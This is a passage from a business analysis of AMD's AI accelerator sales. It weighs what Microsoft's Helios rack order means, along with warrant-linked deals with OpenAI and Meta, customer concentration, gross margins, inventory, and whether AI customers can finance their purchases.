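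AMD still has to build what it has sold. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expects more than 80% revenue growth in 2027*, writes that AMD's growth increasingly depends on delivering AI systems and server processors at scale, and that its product mix will affect how much of that growth becomes profit. AMD's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 56% in the third quarter. AMD expects about 55% in the fourth, when Helios deliveries are due to rise. The expected drop is small, but rising component prices could make it larger. Su said that memory was not the only part getting more expensive, according to 郑 (2026), in *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%*.

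### Why Microsoft's order matters

OpenAI and Meta had a strong financial reason to choose AMD, and a large enough discount can make even a mediocre rack a good purchase. Microsoft has no such announced incentive, so its order is better evidence that customers want Helios itself. The same is true of Oracle's order.

The deal isn't conclusive evidence that Microsoft considers Helios as good as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. Microsoft may have negotiated a large cash discount that neither company has to publish. It also needed more accelerators than Nvidia could supply, so it might have bought Helios even if it thought Vera Rubin was better.

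An order without warrants is also worth more to AMD's shareholders. If AMD's share price reached $600 and OpenAI earned all its shares, AMD would give OpenAI shares worth about $3.9 billion for every 1,000 racks it bought. AMD would give up nothing similar on 1,000 racks for Azure, unless Microsoft has an undisclosed arrangement. Microsoft's order could therefore be much smaller than OpenAI's and still make a meaningful difference to shareholders.

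Through Microsoft, AMD can also reach customers that would never buy a Helios rack. Buying one takes millions of dollars and a building with liquid cooling, but once Microsoft opens the ND MI455X v7 series, companies can rent the accelerators by the hour. A company whose software runs well on them may rent more, which would give Microsoft a reason to order more racks.

Azure's customers could also help AMD improve its software, ROCm. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mostly run their own models, and their engineers can work around faults in ROCm. Azure's customers run many different programs and will find problems that these companies never encounter. AMD would have to fix those problems to keep the business, and the fixes would make its chips easier for everyone to use. Constellation Research writes that success with Helios would give AMD a "beachhead" against Nvidia's combination of chips, networks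 and software.

Smaller clouds such as Vultr and TensorWave also offer AMD accelerators, but many large companies already keep their data and run their programs in Azure. They can use AMD accelerators there without a new contract, a new security review or the cost of moving data to another cloud.

The processors in the deal also matter. AMD's server sales to cloud companies more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Kovar, and processors still brought in about half or more of its data center revenue. If Microsoft buys few Helios racks but many Venice processors, AMD will still benefit.

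### Why it may change little

The most obvious reason to doubt the deal's importance is its undisclosed size. An order of 100 racks would give AMD a customer to cite to other buyers but would hardly affect its revenue.

Microsoft may also diversify AMD's customer base less than it seems to. If OpenAI becomes the main user of Azure's Helios racks, as Shan and colleagues expect, AMD will depend on OpenAI's growth for both its largest direct order and much of what Microsoft buys. Oracle also builds data centers for OpenAI, so demand from three of AMD's five leading Helios customers would depend at least partly on OpenAI. Some of Azure's racks might replace racks that OpenAI would otherwise have bought directly.

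AMD's other large orders are also concentrated among a few customers, with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together accounting for up to 14 gigawatts. If one of them halved its plans, AMD could lose 1 to 3 gigawatts of orders, or $20 billion to $67 billion of racks at the reported price.

For now, the chip shortage reduces this risk, because AMD could probably sell a canceled rack to someone else. That would be harder with Meta's smaller version, which Shan and colleagues consider unattractive to other customers. It would also be harder if several buyers cut back at once, because the shortage would then disappear.

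Customers' own chips also limit AMD's position. Microsoft's Maia chip could leave AMD supplying mostly the racks that Microsoft rents out, and OpenAI is developing an accelerator too. AMD has some protection because these chips still need host processors, and Kovar reports that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC Turin as the host for its first custom accelerators. But a processor brings in much less money than the accelerators it serves, so AMD would still lose revenue if customers replaced its accelerators with their own.

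Shan and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep growing quickly even if AMD gains market share, because the whole market is expanding. They believe Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack will produce tokens at scale before AMD's Helios does. A small share of this very large market would be enough for AMD to meet its 2027 forecast. Microsoft's order makes that more likely, but there is little sign that it threatens Nvidia's lead.

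### Can the customers pay?

AMD announced the Microsoft deal when shares in AI companies were high, but they fell sharply in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off.

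Lower share prices make it harder for AI companies to raise money. Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing in late October, Wheatley reports. If investors pay less for its shares than it hoped, it will have less to spend on computing. AMD's $5 billion would cover about 11–12% of the cost of 2 gigawatts at the reported rack price, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

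A fall in AMD's share price would also make its racks more expensive for customers with warrants. In the earlier example, the customer's net cost is $5 billion when AMD's shares are at $500, but $6.25 billion if they fall to $375. OpenAI and Meta would get a smaller discount in a downturn, when they might need it most. They would also be less likely to earn the last of their shares, which depend on a price of $600.

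AMD's investments in its customers add to its financial risk. It has committed $6 billion to Anthropic and Meta, nearly half of the $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. If Anthropic ran into trouble, AMD could lose both an order and part of its investment. AMD's risks also go beyond unsold chips, since its long list of standard warnings to investors includes its ability to meet "financial obligations under guarantees, leases and other commercial commitments".

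Eastmoney reports that AMD's inventory had risen to $11.5 billion, mainly to prepare for data center orders. Building up stock makes sense while customers are waiting for racks and parts are scarce. But if customers delayed their orders, AMD would be left with expensive memory and chips that lose value as newer generations arrive, such as the MI500 series it plans to launch in 2027.

On the November earnings call, an analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. She replied that AMD had planned the deployments with its customers and had "good visibility" into land, power and the other infrastructure they needed.

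This answers part of the question. A customer that has already arranged a building and electricity is less likely to leave its racks in storage, and it has usually spent a lot of money that canceling would waste. But in the reply that Kovar quotes, Su did not say how the customers would pay. She also spoke on 3 November, two days before the heavy fall in technology shares that Reuters described.

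Microsoft is in a stronger position than OpenAI or Anthropic because it can pay for racks from the profits of its existing businesses, without relying on new investors or a rise in AMD's share price. Its main exposure is through OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would need fewer accelerators. It could rent the Helios racks to other customers or use them for Copilot, but it would have less reason to order more.
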